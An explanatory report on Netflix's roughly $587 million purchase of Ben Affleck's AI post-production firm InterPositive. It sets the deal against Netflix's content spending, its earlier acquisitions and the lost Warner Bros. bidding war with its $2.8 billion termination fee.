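# Netflix's $587 million purchase of InterPositive and its corporate context

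## Netflix's acquisitions and use of AI before the deal

In March 2026 the streaming company Netflix bought InterPositive, a small firm that the actor and director Ben Affleck had founded to make artificial intelligence tools for filmmakers. Netflix paid about $587 million in cash, according to its first-quarter accounts (Netflix, 2026). Six days before announcing the purchase, Netflix lost the Hollywood studio Warner Bros. to Paramount Skydance and received a $2.8 billion termination fee, a sum fixed in a merger agreement that one side pays the other if the deal falls through in specified circumstances.

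InterPositive's tools are for post-production, the work on a film after shooting, such as editing, colour, sound and visual effects. That work starts with the dailies, the footage a production shoots each day. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) described software that helps filmmakers adjust colours, apply effects and reframe shots in a film they have already made, rather than create a new one. The whole team moved to Netflix, with Affleck as a senior adviser, according to the company's announcement, *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*. A week later Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck's AI Firm* (2026) gave the first account of the price, and said that the sellers would get part of the money, called an earnout, only if InterPositive met performance targets.

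The purchase was unusual for Netflix, which had made its own technology for most of its history and had bought almost no companies in the three years before 2026.

### Monthly fees and the cost of content

Netflix began renting DVDs by mail in 1998, added streaming in 2007 and stopped renting discs in 2023. Nearly all of its revenue now comes from monthly membership fees. At the end of 2025, its plans cost the equivalent of $1 to $37 a month, depending on the country and features. Netflix (2026) told shareholders in January that it had passed 325 million paid memberships in the last quarter of 2025. Advertising, which it had been selling for three years, brought in a little over $1.5 billion that year.

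Netflix's revenue rose 16% in 2025 to $45.2 billion. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, puts the operating margin at 29.5%. This is the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. The margin would have been close to 31% without a charge of about $619 million over a tax dispute in Brazil, which Netflix (2025) recorded in the third quarter.

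Netflix's largest cost by far is content, its word for the series, films, games and live programmes that it makes or licenses. Netflix pays for a production while the crew is still making it, often long before anyone can watch it, and records the spending as an asset. It then writes off that asset against revenue over the period in which it expects people to watch, with the largest charges at the start. In its annual report for 2022, Netflix (2023) expected to write off more than 90% of an average title within four years of its release. The yearly charge, called amortization, came to $16.4 billion in 2025, just over half of the company's total operating costs. Netflix spent more than that in cash, about $17.7 billion. Of this, $17.1 billion went into additions to content and $0.6 billion reduced what it owed for titles already on the service.

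In 2020 the same charge was $10.8 billion and the operating margin was 18%. Content spending and profitability rose together because a series costs the same to make however many households watch it, so each new subscriber adds revenue and very little cost. Co-chief executive Ted Sarandos described this to analysts in July 2025 as the company's model in action (Investing.com, *Earnings call transcript*, 2025). Netflix also lists its largely fixed content costs as a business risk, because it might not be able to cut them to match if growth slowed. At the end of 2025 it had $24.0 billion of content obligations, $11.5 billion of which fell due within twelve months.

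Netflix spends so much on content that it has an obvious interest in anything that makes production cheaper or gets more on screen for the same money. A 1% saving on the cash it spent on content in 2025 would have been worth about $177 million. Production tools can reduce only part of that spending, however. In the first quarter of 2025, licensed content accounted for $2.0 billion of the $3.8 billion in content costs that Netflix charged against revenue, and its own productions accounted for the remaining $1.8 billion. Post-production is only one part of what those productions cost.

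### More builder than buyer

Netflix delivers its video over its own network, Open Connect, and its recommendation system is two decades old. In the second quarter of 2025, it finished moving its advertising business onto an in-house system, the Netflix Ads Suite. Co-chief executive Greg Peters said Netflix made the switch because it could release new features faster with its own software. The company spent $3.4 billion on technology and development in 2025, mostly on staff who maintain and improve the service.

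Netflix learned to make programmes more gradually. On the July 2025 earnings call (Netflix, 2025), Sarandos recalled that the company had no production capability when it first ordered original series. Outside studios made *House of Cards* and all its other originals for the first three years, before Netflix produced *Stranger Things* itself. It still orders shows from Universal, Paramount, Lionsgate and the television arms of Disney and Warner. Sarandos called the mix of partners and in-house work "a scaling tool", meaning that Netflix uses outside studios to make more programmes rather than to make up for a lack of ability.

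An analyst on the same call asked whether Netflix might want to own a studio or a library of successful titles as the media industry consolidated. Spencer Neumann, the chief financial officer, answered that the company had "historically been more builders than buyers". He said Netflix considered whether a purchase was a big opportunity, whether it would strengthen the company's entertainment or capabilities, and whether it would speed up the existing strategy, and weighed these against how much it would distract the company. Netflix planned to use spare cash to buy back its own shares. It did so in 2025, spending $9.1 billion on buybacks and $17 million on acquisitions, although by December it had also signed the agreement to buy Warner Bros.

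The main exceptions to the rule came between September 2021 and October 2022. The dates below come from secondary lists by the news site What's on Netflix (*Every Major Acquisition In Netflix's History*) and a Spanish government database of start-ups (startups.one.gob.es).

| Date | Company | Business | Price, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Roald Dahl Story Company | Rights to Dahl's books and characters | About $700 million (press reports) |
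| September 2021 | Night School Studio | Games | – |
| November 2021 | Scanline VFX | Visual effects | – |
| March 2022 | Next Games | Games | $73 million |
| March 2022 | Boss Fight Entertainment | Games | – |
| July 2022 | Animal Logic | Animation | – |
| October 2022 | Spry Fox | Games | – |

Netflix's cash-flow statements give only one total for acquisitions each year, so they cannot confirm the prices of individual deals. The totals were nothing in 2020, $788 million in 2021, $757 million in 2022, nothing in 2023 or 2024, and $17 million in 2025. The press figure for the Roald Dahl Story Company fits within the 2021 total and would account for most of it. The *Netflix M&A Summary* from the deal database Mergr gives a price of $73 million for Next Games and ranks it as the largest purchase Netflix had ever made. That ranking must be wrong, because Netflix bought only a few companies in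 2021 and at least one of them must have cost much more for the total to reach $788 million. If the $73 million price is correct, about $680 million of the 2022 spending went on other companies. Buyers pay when a deal closes, which can be months after it is announced, so the 2022 total may include purchases announced in late 2021.

Buying the Roald Dahl Story Company gave Netflix characters it could use in films, series, games, stage shows and merchandise without asking permission. It already had an agreement to adapt some of the books. Scanline, founded in 1989 and with offices in seven cities from Vancouver to Seoul, had worked on *Stranger Things* and several other Netflix titles before the sale. Animal Logic, the studio behind *The Lego Movie* and *Happy Feet*, was making two animated films for Netflix when the company announced the purchase. Fortune (2022) reported that the deal would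 give Netflix more ownership of its catalogue, a point on which critics had compared it unfavourably with Disney+ and HBO Max. The four games studios supplied staff for a business Netflix was just entering.

Netflix tended to buy suppliers it already knew or people with skills it was short of. Its acquisitions from 2020 to 2025 cost about $1.6 billion in cash in total, little more than a month of content spending at the 2025 rate. InterPositive cost about three-quarters of what Netflix had spent on all its acquisitions, including a famous author's estate, in 2021, its busiest year for purchases.

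Netflix's earlier purchase of Scanline, an effects house, included Eyeline, which Sarandos described as Scanline's production innovation group. Eyeline put the first AI-generated footage into a Netflix series.

### *El Eternauta* and the first generated footage

Generative AI is software trained on examples that produces new images, video, sound or text. Netflix had used other kinds of machine learning for years, mainly to decide which titles to show each member. Its use of generative AI in making programmes was newer, and until 2025 viewers mostly did not see the results. Filmmakers used it for shot planning and for previsualization, the rough moving sketches of a scene that a director makes before the shoot.

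*El Eternauta* (*The Eternaut*), a science fiction series from Argentina, went further in the spring of 2025. Its makers wanted a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, and Eyeline worked with them to create the sequence with AI tools for the finished episode. Sarandos told analysts in July that none of the company's own films or series had shown viewers "GenAI final footage" before. Final footage is what viewers see, as opposed to sketches that the crew throws away. Netflix reported 29 million views for the series in its shareholder letter for the quarter, which Licensing International (2025) reprinted as *Netflix Releases Q2 Financial Report*. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours people watched by the running time.

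Sarandos said that Eyeline had completed the sequence ten times faster than traditional visual effects tools and methods would have allowed. He also said that the cost of doing it the traditional way "just wouldn't have been feasible" for a show on that budget.

The second claim makes the first less reliable as a measurement. If the production could not have afforded the shot by the old method, nobody made it that way, and "ten times" compares a real schedule with an estimated one. Sarandos gave no hours or costs and did not describe the conventional workflow he had in mind. He was also speaking to investors, about one sequence in one series. The claim could still be accurate, since effects artists routinely estimate the time and cost of shots, and Netflix owned an effects company that could do so. But it is poor evidence for how much time AI would save across a whole production or a year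 of productions.

The budget claim may be the more telling of the two, because it describes AI adding something to a series. The producers got a shot they would otherwise have gone without, and presumably spent money on it that they would not have spent on effects before. *El Eternauta* therefore gave investors little evidence that AI would reduce Netflix's spending on content. Sarandos drew the same lesson from *Pedro Páramo*, a Mexican film he had discussed with analysts the previous quarter. He said techniques such as de-aging, which makes an actor look younger, had once been available only to big productions but no longer were. AI, he said, would help creators make films and series "better, not just cheaper".

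### Rules for production partners

Since outside companies make many of Netflix's programmes, it also had to decide what those companies could do with AI. In August 2025 it published guidance for them under the title *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, which asked partners to tell their contact at Netflix about any use they planned. Low-risk uses were unlikely to need a legal review if the production could meet five conditions:

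- The output did not copy recognisable features of material that the production did not own.
- The tools did not store the production's material, reuse it or train on it.
- The work took place, where possible, in a secure business version of the software.
- Whatever the tools generated was temporary and stayed out of the finished programme.
- AI did not replace performances, or work covered by union agreements, without consent.

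Anything that involved final footage, a performer's likeness, personal data or somebody else's intellectual property needed written approval first.

A shot like the collapsing building would have required approval under the guidance because it ended up on screen. The condition on training affected post-production more widely, because dailies are production material. A tool that learns from a film's own footage, as InterPositive's does, could not have counted as a routine use, and an outside supplier would have had to clear it with Netflix.

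The use of generative AI was less sensitive elsewhere in the company. In July 2025 Peters told analysts that Netflix was piloting a search feature that let members ask in ordinary language for something like a dark psychological thriller from the 1980s and refine the results in conversation. He also expected the technology to lower the cost of advertisements set in the world of a particular show. By January 2026, according to that month's letter to shareholders, Netflix was testing tools for such advertisements, planning advertising campaigns with AI models, and using AI to improve subtitles in different languages and match titles with viewers. The letter, which came six weeks before the InterPositive announcement, also mentioned support for creative teams but named no tool for editing, grading or repairing the picture itself.

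## InterPositive from 2022 to the sale

Ben Affleck had been developing tools for that kind of repair since 2022, and hardly anyone in Hollywood knew. He named his company InterPositive after the interpositive, a positive print that film labs make from the edited camera negative.

Affleck talked about InterPositive's origins on a GQ podcast in October 2026, seven months after the sale. According to Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026), he had liked computers since he was young and became interested in visual effects as film went digital. He learned enough Python to write scripts, which he called pretty bad. He also used his fame to get into companies such as Google and OpenAI and ask their engineers what they were working on.

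Generative video alarmed Affleck at first. He rang his friend and business partner Matt Damon and told him they should make as many films as they could because "we're finished", The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) reported. The alarm faded as he saw more of it. In an interview that Netflix released with the purchase, quoted in TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*, he said the early video "would often fall apart". He concluded that the engineers knew a lot of mathematics but very little about how a crew lights and shoots a scene. He raised money and hired engineers to build something that fit the work of a film crew.

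All of this comes from Affleck, who spoke after selling the company. Public filings from before the sale provide some of the information he didn't.

### Fin Bone LLC

Affleck incorporated the company as Fin Bone LLC, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026). Fin Bone applied for a US trademark on the word INTERPOSITIVE on 1 October 2025, according to trademarkregistration.app's *INTERPOSITIVE*, a copy of the register entry. Two months later the US patent office granted Affleck a patent that belonged to InterPositive, LLC. The company may have changed its name that autumn, or there may have been two companies all along, since Affleck said on the podcast that he had used a second one to create the training data.

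The secrecy kept InterPositive largely unknown in the AI field. Someone who deals regularly with AI start-ups told TheWrap that neither they nor the many colleagues they asked had heard of the company. Two other people in the field knew that Affleck was working on something but not what it was. On the morning of the announcement, a LinkedIn search for the name turned up an effects company in Budapest.

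InterPositive had about 16 engineers, researchers, producers and creative staff, though Bloomberg Law put the number at about a dozen. Joe Penna, the chief creative technologist, was a film director who had worked at Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Wes Palmer, the creative technology manager, had come from Eyeline, the Netflix effects group that created the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*. He joined in July 2025, some eight months before Netflix bought InterPositive.

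InterPositive's known investor is RedBird Capital Partners, a private investment firm run by Gerry Cardinale. RedBird had also given Affleck and Damon $100 million to start their production company, Artists Equity, according to Celebrity Net Worth. RedBird therefore had money in both InterPositive's tools and a production company that might use them. Karen Moltenbrey, in *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep’s clothing?*, repeated an unconfirmed rumour that Damon and Cardinale were co-founders of InterPositive. Affleck has said only that he was not the sole owner. Without knowing the other owners' shares, outsiders can't work out how much of Netflix's money went to him.

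### The patents

Affleck filed his patents under his legal name, Benjamin Géza Affleck-Boldt. His law firm, Marshall, Gerstein & Borun, says in *Patent Strategy Behind a Breakout AI Company* that it put together an accelerated international portfolio in the years before the sale. Beverly Boy, a video production company, lists 14 filings in *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck’s AI Patent Filings*, including three US patents granted between October and December 2025 and 11 international applications.

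That list is missing at least one patent. Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026) reproduces a letter in which a US patent examiner quotes another granted patent, number 12,322,036. It covers a way of training AI models with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The examiner was rejecting Affleck's November 2024 application to patent a way of training on a mixture of real footage and synthetic data, which the examiner found obvious given the lidar patent and what other people had already published. The office calls this a final rejection, although an applicant can still amend the claims, ask for another examination or appeal. Netflix now owns the application.

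Another filing from November 2024, Affleck's application, forecast savings of "at least 10% to 20%" on below-the-line costs, which are everything except the writers, directors, producers and main cast. He expected productions to spend about 50% less on visual effects, 70% less on background actors and stand-ins, 40% less on set dressing and 30% less on the art department. In a made-up example, the technology cut a $32.1 million below-the-line budget by $7 million, or about 22%. The trade publication Deadline obtained the filing, and Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* repeated the figures.

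Those are the applicant's own guesses about a hypothetical film, and patent examiners do not check business forecasts. They are still evidence of what Affleck thought he was building in 2024. Extras, set dressing and additional shooting units are costs of the shoot, and software that only tidied up finished footage would hardly reduce them. To save 70% on background actors, a production has to film fewer of them and use the software to create the rest.

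### From an open model to one film

InterPositive has never published a technical description of its system. The outline below comes from interviews and patents, and the details are partly inferred from how video models usually work.

InterPositive started with models that others had built. Affleck said on the podcast that his own footage served as late-stage training for open models, which anyone may download and adapt, because he wanted them to carry out specific, separate tasks. Training a video model from scratch to produce plausible video normally takes an enormous number of clips, and the largest companies have spent billions of dollars on their AI models. A company with 16 employees could not do the same. Retraining an existing model for a narrow job takes far less material, which fits Affleck's remark in Netflix's announcement that InterPositive's datasets and models were "deliberately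 smaller".

To get that footage, Affleck filmed for about eight months with many cameras and a lot of equipment, on a controlled soundstage set up like a full production. He has not described the scenes, but on a stage the crew knows every lens, lamp and camera position, and can repeat a shot with one thing changed. For example, they could film a woman at a table with the window light on and then again with it off, and the model could learn relighting from the two shots. One of the international applications has "parameter variation" in its title, which suggests that InterPositive did something of this kind.

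The model also had to interpret footage in a cinematographer's terms. The patent from December 2025 covers a captioner, a model that describes how the crew shot a piece of footage. The film analyst Stephen Follows (2026) read all 68 pages for *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company*. He explained that while most vision systems learn to identify objects such as dogs or cars, this one learns to recognise focal length, camera movement and angle, and depth of field (how much of the picture is in focus). It also detects when one object blocks another and how nearby things shift faster than distant ones as the camera moves. The training starts with clips that already have descriptions. The software extracts single frames, converts them into a form that a model can process, and attaches labels for each of these features.

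Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later found a good reason to take that trouble. Working with more than 100 filmmakers, they concluded that models fail to follow cinematic instructions because the captions they were trained on lack precise film vocabulary, according to a summary on daily.dev. A larger model would not solve this, because a director cannot request a slow push towards an actor's face if no training clips are labelled as showing one.

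The lidar patent describes matching flat video to laser measurements of the set, along with records of camera settings, composition and lighting, so that the model learns where objects are in space. This depth information should help with any task where the camera appears to move, because objects at different distances have to shift by different amounts.

Every production starts from the same base model, which is the result of all this training. The production then feeds in its dailies and gets what TheWrap called a "mini-model", a project-specific model adapted to the footage of that film or series and used only there. InterPositive has not said how the adaptation works. Developers usually continue the training briefly on the new material, and they often leave most of the base model unchanged and adjust a small added part. The adaptation adds the faces, costumes, sets and light of one film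 to what the base model learned about films in general.

### Seven jobs in post-production

According to TheWrap, InterPositive's tools could handle missing shots, reframing, lighting and backgrounds. In the Netflix video quoted in Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026), Affleck also mentioned the wires that hold up stunt performers. Bloomberg Law mentioned colour, and Follows mentioned continuity errors, such as a glass that is full in one shot and empty in the next.

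The jobs vary widely in how much new imagery they require. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from how such tools generally work.

| Job | What the software has to make |
|---|---|
| Colour | Nothing new; it alters the pixels that are there |
| Lighting | New brightness, shadows and reflections on what the crew filmed |
| Stunt wires | Thin patches of whatever was behind the wire |
| Reframing | Nothing if the editor crops inwards; new edges if the frame gets wider |
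| Continuity | A replacement for the object that changed |
| Backgrounds | Everything behind the actors |
| Missing shots | Whole frames, usually 24 for each second |

Relighting footage is difficult because a leather jacket and a white tablecloth respond differently to the same lamp, while a simple filter tints the whole picture at once. USC Viterbi's *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking* (2025) explained how researchers at the University of Southern California use AI models to work out what each surface in a frame is made of, then light the frame again with synthetic lamps in 3D. InterPositive faces the same problem but may solve it differently.

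### A missing close-up

Suppose a director has filmed a man and a woman quarreling in a diner. She has several takes of the whole table and a close-up of the man, but no close-up of the woman. While editing, she finds that the scene depends on the woman's face when she decides to leave. Directors usually cut around a missing shot like this or bring back the actress and crew to reshoot in the diner.

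According to the company, the production would first put its dailies into InterPositive's base model and get its own model back. The captioner would probably label the diner shots by lens, angle and light so the software could find the right comparisons. The editor would then choose the moment in the wide take and ask for a close-up, most likely in the terms she would use with a camera operator: a longer lens, at eye level, with the man's shoulder at the edge of the frame. Affleck has said he wanted the tools to match the vocabulary of directors and cinematographers, but he has not shown what the controls look like.

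The model would then produce the frames. It could take the woman's movement and expression from the wide take, and her skin, hair and costume from closer shots elsewhere in the film. The window behind her would come from other angles on the diner. The director could reject a version, change the framing and try again. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, described filmmakers adjusting and refining shots in this way with data from their own production. An artist would probably finish by matching the grain and colour to the shots on either side.

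As a rough example, if the woman's face is 100 pixels across in the wide take and 1,000 in the close-up, the close-up needs a hundred times as many pixels to cover it. At most 1% of them could come directly from the take. The model has to supply the rest by predicting what her face would have looked like up close.

The case is harder if the actress looks down at the menu in every wide take and so never gives the reaction. A model could still generate a plausible look of decision. In a Netflix video quoted by TheWrap, Affleck said the technology was "not a way of imposing a new set of reactions". This is a promise about how people will use the tool, and it allows a close-up built from something she did on set but not an invented look. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that the software couldn't generate one.

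### Text prompts and new pixels

Netflix and Affleck were both careful to distinguish InterPositive from systems that make video from a written prompt. Such a system usually starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a clip that fits the prompt. It has not been trained on the film that the clip is for, so a director who asks twice for a woman in a diner will probably get two different women and two different diners, which makes it hard to cut the clips into a scene. A project-specific model's training material already includes the actress and the diner. Stone said that this gave directors the control and consistency that are hard to get from other AI tools.

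No Film School's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Backed Startup* went further, describing the announcement as being about tools for filmmaking "and not generative AI video models". That is wrong if it means that the software creates no new content. A tool that fills in a shot nobody filmed creates every pixel of it, even if it learned the face from real footage. Such a tool is generative AI by the ordinary definition, since it learns from examples and produces new images. An editing program that searches the dailies for the best available reaction shot is different because it only offers frames that a camera recorded.

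InterPositive's own patent filings refer freely to generating video. The lidar patent's claims mention the "realism and quality of generated video content", and one of the international applications is for AI-driven generation of video to professional film standards. *Bespoke AI models are the next big thing in filmmaking* (Charles Pulliam-Moore, 2026) more accurately describes the company as having a different approach to generative AI.

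Affleck described the tool more carefully, saying it was not about "generating something from nothing". That is a fair description, because the filmmaker has to shoot a film before the model has anything to learn from, and the output stays close to that footage. Work on colour, wires and most relighting is clearly repair. Work on backgrounds is harder to call repair, and supplying missing shots, the first job TheWrap listed, means making new pictures.

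### What the base model learned from

InterPositive also promoted its model as trained without public assets or copyrighted material, TheWrap reported, and contrasted this with companies that collect whatever they can find online. Affleck said on the podcast that he had made his own dataset to avoid training on other people's work.

In the same answer, Affleck said that the dataset was for the late-stage training of open models, which their developers had already trained on other data. Developers of large video models have commonly used clips gathered from the internet, often without asking the owners. Affleck named no model in the answer that Europa Press quoted, so outsiders cannot check what the earlier training used. InterPositive's statement may be accurate about its own training and still leave out most of what the finished model learned from. If the open models had used only licensed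 footage, the claim would also be true of the earlier training, and the company would have had good reason to advertise that.

TheWrap also wrote that the model trained "solely on dailies" from one production. That description must be incomplete, because the same article mentions the soundstage. A film might have a hundred hours of dailies, which is enough to learn what one diner looks like but far too little to learn from scratch how people walk or how light falls. The statement makes sense if it refers only to the last step, which turns the base model into a project-specific one.

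Consent is easiest to establish for the soundstage footage, because InterPositive could agree terms with everyone on the stage before filming. It is harder to establish for the dailies, which a production company usually owns but which consist largely of actors at work. Affleck's statement for Netflix said that the models focused on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances", which is plausible for the base model. But in the video he explained that the tool could only understand a role because it was "trained on the character that the actor has already built", so a project-specific model does learn from performances. An actor who agreed to appear in a film has not obviously agreed to that, and Netflix's guidance from August 2025 would require a production to get consent before AI replaced any part of a performance.

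It is also unclear whether everything a model learns from one film stays with that film. Affleck said that filmmakers control their own model. But Bloomberg Law reported that the software "learns as it goes", and the application that the examiner rejected covers updating a model with feedback from real productions. Stone expected early productions to help Netflix improve the technology. Those productions could help by reporting faults, without any of their footage reaching the base model. Studios that lend their dailies would presumably want a written guarantee that their footage will be kept out of it.

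### David Fincher's film

InterPositive began showing its work to outsiders a few months before the end of 2025, and Netflix was immediately interested. The only production known to have used the tools around that time is a David Fincher film with Brad Pitt. Bloomberg reported this in March 2026, and Moneywise repeated it.

The description fits *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, which Fincher directed for Netflix from Quentin Tarantino's screenplay. Pitt plays a retired stuntman in the Hollywood of 1977. Jordan Ruimy (2026), in *‘The Adventures of Cliff Booth’ Wraps Six-Month Production*, reported the end of the shoot in mid-January, about seven weeks before Netflix announced the purchase. Fincher's team must have used the tools during the shoot or early in the editing, possibly as a trial. Netflix scheduled the film for IMAX cinemas from 25 November 2026 and for its streaming service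 from 23 December, according to Kristin Iversen (2026), in *David Fincher’s THE FURTHER MIS-ADVENTURES OF CLIFF BOOTH Is Coming This Fall*.

Nobody has said which shots the software worked on, or whether any of them are in the finished film. It may have been used to remove wires and alter backgrounds, since the film is a period picture about a stuntman, but that is a guess. The film also went through major reshoots, according to the headline of What's on Netflix's *Brad Pitt’s ‘Once Upon a Time’ Sequel*. Fincher evidently still needed cameras and actors for much of the missing material, as one would expect if scenes had changed and weren't just missing a shot.

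Having Fincher as a user was still of some value to InterPositive. He is known for demanding many takes and closely controlling the image, so his willingness to try the tools counts for more than an ordinary customer's would, though it is little evidence of how well they worked. When the deal was announced, Stone admitted that InterPositive did not yet have a "fully complete and ready to go tool for every production".

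### Affleck on AI before the sale

Affleck spoke about AI several times while InterPositive was still secret. In November 2024 he told an investor conference held by the television channel CNBC that AI would take over the slower and costlier work in filmmaking that called for less creativity. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," he said, and he wondered aloud whether it should take a thousand people to render something, according to The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks*.

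The audience heard a film star with opinions about technology, but he also owned a company that meant to do some of that work more cheaply. He had filed a provisional patent application in June 2024, and in November, the month of the conference, he filed the application containing the forecast of a 50% cut in effects costs. He was putting money and time behind his prediction, so it may well have been sincere, but he also stood to gain if it came true.

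By the end of 2025, Affleck's emphasis had shifted. He joined hundreds of others in Hollywood in signing up to the Creators Coalition on AI, which called for responsible, "human-centered innovation" and said it did not reject the technology outright. In January 2026, he and Damon told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI could not replace real storytelling. *Why Ben Affleck and Matt Damon Think AI Is Bad for Storytelling* (Abdullahi, Ticong and Johnivan, 2026) covered the conversation. Clips of Affleck's remarks spread widely, and many people took him for a sceptic.

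The A.V. Club accused Affleck of no longer talking about costs once he had something to sell. It pointed out that the application discussed recruiting "ambassadors" to get directors used to AI, and that the "creators" he now praised all seemed to have jobs he had held. His tone did change, but his opinions were compatible, since in both 2024 and 2026 he thought AI would do badly at writing and acting and well at laborious technical work. He talked to investors about the technical work and to Rogan's listeners about the writing. Neither audience knew about InterPositive, and by January Netflix had already seen what it could do.

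## The contest for Warner Bros. and the $2.8 billion fee

While Netflix was looking at Affleck's tools in the winter of 2025–26, it was attempting the largest purchase in its history. On 4 December 2025 it agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery (Warner) for about $72 billion, more than a hundred times what it later paid for InterPositive. Five months earlier, Netflix's finance chief had told analysts that the company was more of a builder than a buyer.

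Warner had already disclosed that it was open to selling all or part of its business. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes what followed as a messy bidding war. It ended twelve weeks after Netflix signed, and Netflix never raised its price.

### Netflix's offer for the studios and streaming

Warner had two main businesses. One made films and series, from *Harry Potter* to *Sinners*, and ran HBO and the streaming service HBO Max. The other ran television networks, including CNN, TNT and Discovery. Netflix wanted only the first. Under the agreement, Warner would move the networks into a separate company, Discovery Global, and Warner's shareholders would receive shares in it. Netflix would then buy the rest of Warner.

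Netflix offered $27.75 per Warner share, with $23.25 in cash and $4.50 in Netflix stock. In their joint announcement, the companies valued the deal at $72.0 billion, or $82.7 billion including debt.

For the stock portion, Warner's shareholders would get $4.50 worth of Netflix shares only if those shares traded between roughly $98 and $120 shortly before the sale closed. Below that range, the number of shares would stop rising to offset the lower price, so the payment would lose value. Netflix stock ended 2025 at a little over $90. At that price, the stock portion was worth 20 or 30 cents less than $4.50.

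### Paramount's offer for the whole company

Paramount, run by David Ellison, wanted all of Warner, including the networks. Ellison's company Skydance had bought Paramount for $8 billion earlier in 2025. On 8 December, four days after Netflix signed its agreement, Paramount offered Warner's shareholders $30 a share in cash. This was a hostile bid, made directly to shareholders without the support of Warner's board. Paramount complained that Warner's management had "never engaged meaningfully" with its earlier offers.

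| Date | Bidder | Price per Warner share | Payment | What the bidder would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Netflix | $27.75 | $23.25 cash, $4.50 Netflix stock | Studios and streaming |
| 8 December 2025 | Paramount | $30.00 | Cash | The whole company |
| 19 January 2026 | Netflix | $27.75 | Cash | Studios and streaming |
| Late February 2026 | Paramount | $31.00 | Cash | The whole company |

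Paramount offered $30 a share for all of Warner, while Netflix offered $27.75 and would have left shareholders with a stake in Discovery Global. Netflix's offer was therefore worth more if that stake was worth more than $2.25 per Warner share. With about 2.6 billion Warner shares, the break-even value for all of Discovery Global, after its debts, was about $5.9 billion.

Discovery Global did not yet exist, so its shares had no market price. Paramount argued that they would be worth about $1 each, which would have made its own bid clearly better. Warner's board thought the networks were worth more. It also doubted whether Paramount could raise the money. In late December, Larry Ellison, David's father and the co-founder of the software company Oracle, personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the financing.

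Warner's leaders repeatedly backed Netflix in the weeks that followed, according to Grantham-Philips. Either buyer would need approval from competition authorities, so shareholders had to consider how likely each sale was to go through and how long it would take, as well as the price.

### From stock to cash, and from $30 to $31

On 19 January 2026, Netflix and Warner amended their agreement so that Netflix would pay the same price, $27.75 a share, entirely in cash. Warner shareholders were no longer exposed to Netflix's falling stock, and Paramount lost one of the simplest arguments for its own offer, which had been all cash from the start.

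It also meant Netflix would have to borrow more. The company had $9.0 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and already owed about $14.5 billion, so most of the $72 billion would have to come from new debt. Netflix stopped buying back shares while the deal was pending.

In February, Paramount offered Warner shareholders a ticking fee, an extra payment if its purchase took a long time to complete. It also promised to cover the $2.8 billion that Warner would owe Netflix for leaving their agreement. Warner, meanwhile, was preparing for a March shareholder vote on the Netflix deal. It began mailing shareholders the formal documents on or around 17 February, according to Netflix's *WBD Files Definitive Proxy Statement and Schedules Special Meeting for March* (2026).

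That same day, Netflix gave Warner seven days to negotiate with Paramount. Merger agreements usually restrict a seller's talks with other bidders, so Warner needed Netflix's permission. Netflix took a risk by agreeing, but if it had refused, Paramount could have told shareholders that they had never seen its best offer.

Paramount raised its price to $31 a share. The extra dollar lifted the break-even value of Discovery Global to $3.25 per Warner share, or about $8.5 billion. On 26 February Warner's board decided that Paramount's offer was now better. Netflix had four business days to improve its own offer but declined within hours. Warner ended its agreement with Netflix the next day and signed with Paramount.

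### Who owed the fee and who paid it

Warner owed the termination fee under its agreement with Netflix, which allowed it to leave for a better offer if it compensated Netflix. Such fees are common in large mergers because the first bidder spends months working with lawyers and bankers and arranging financing, and its offer gives later bidders a price to beat. The $2.8 billion fee was just under 4% of the $72 billion Netflix had agreed to pay.

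The agreement also protected Warner. If regulators had blocked the sale, Netflix would have owed Warner $5.8 billion.

Paramount paid the fee to Netflix on Warner's behalf on 27 February, as Warner ended its agreement with Netflix and signed one with Paramount, according to Netflix's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Paramount would have borne the cost eventually anyway, since it was about to own Warner and its debts. But paying immediately made its offer safer for Warner's shareholders, because Paramount took on most of the risk of losing the money if the merger collapsed. If Warner had paid and the merger had then collapsed, its shareholders would have been left with no buyer and a company that was $2.8 billion poorer.

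The fee came to about $1.07 per Warner share, so Paramount was in effect paying about $32 a share, of which shareholders would receive $31. Netflix received the fee immediately and would keep it even if regulators blocked Paramount's purchase.

### The fee in Netflix's first-quarter profit

Netflix recorded the fee under "interest and other income", a line that normally contains items such as interest on bank deposits and foreign currency gains or losses. Because this line comes below operating income in the accounts, the fee did not affect the operating margin, which rose from 31.7% to 32.3%. It did greatly increase net income, the profit left after interest and tax.

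| $ billion | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 3.35 | 3.96 |
| Interest expense | –0.18 | –0.26 |
| Interest and other income | 0.05 | 2.85 |
| Profit before tax | 3.21 | 6.55 |
| Income tax | –0.32 | –1.26 |
| Net income | 2.89 | 5.28 |

Net income rose 83%, while operating income, which measures the streaming business itself, rose 18%.

Netflix probably kept roughly $2 billion of the fee after tax and the cost of the abandoned deal. Its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in January, forecast first-quarter net income of $3.26 billion, or 76 cents a share. Actual net income was about $2.0 billion above that forecast, and earnings were $1.23 a share. Operating income beat the forecast by only about $50 million, so nearly all of the extra net income must have come from the fee.

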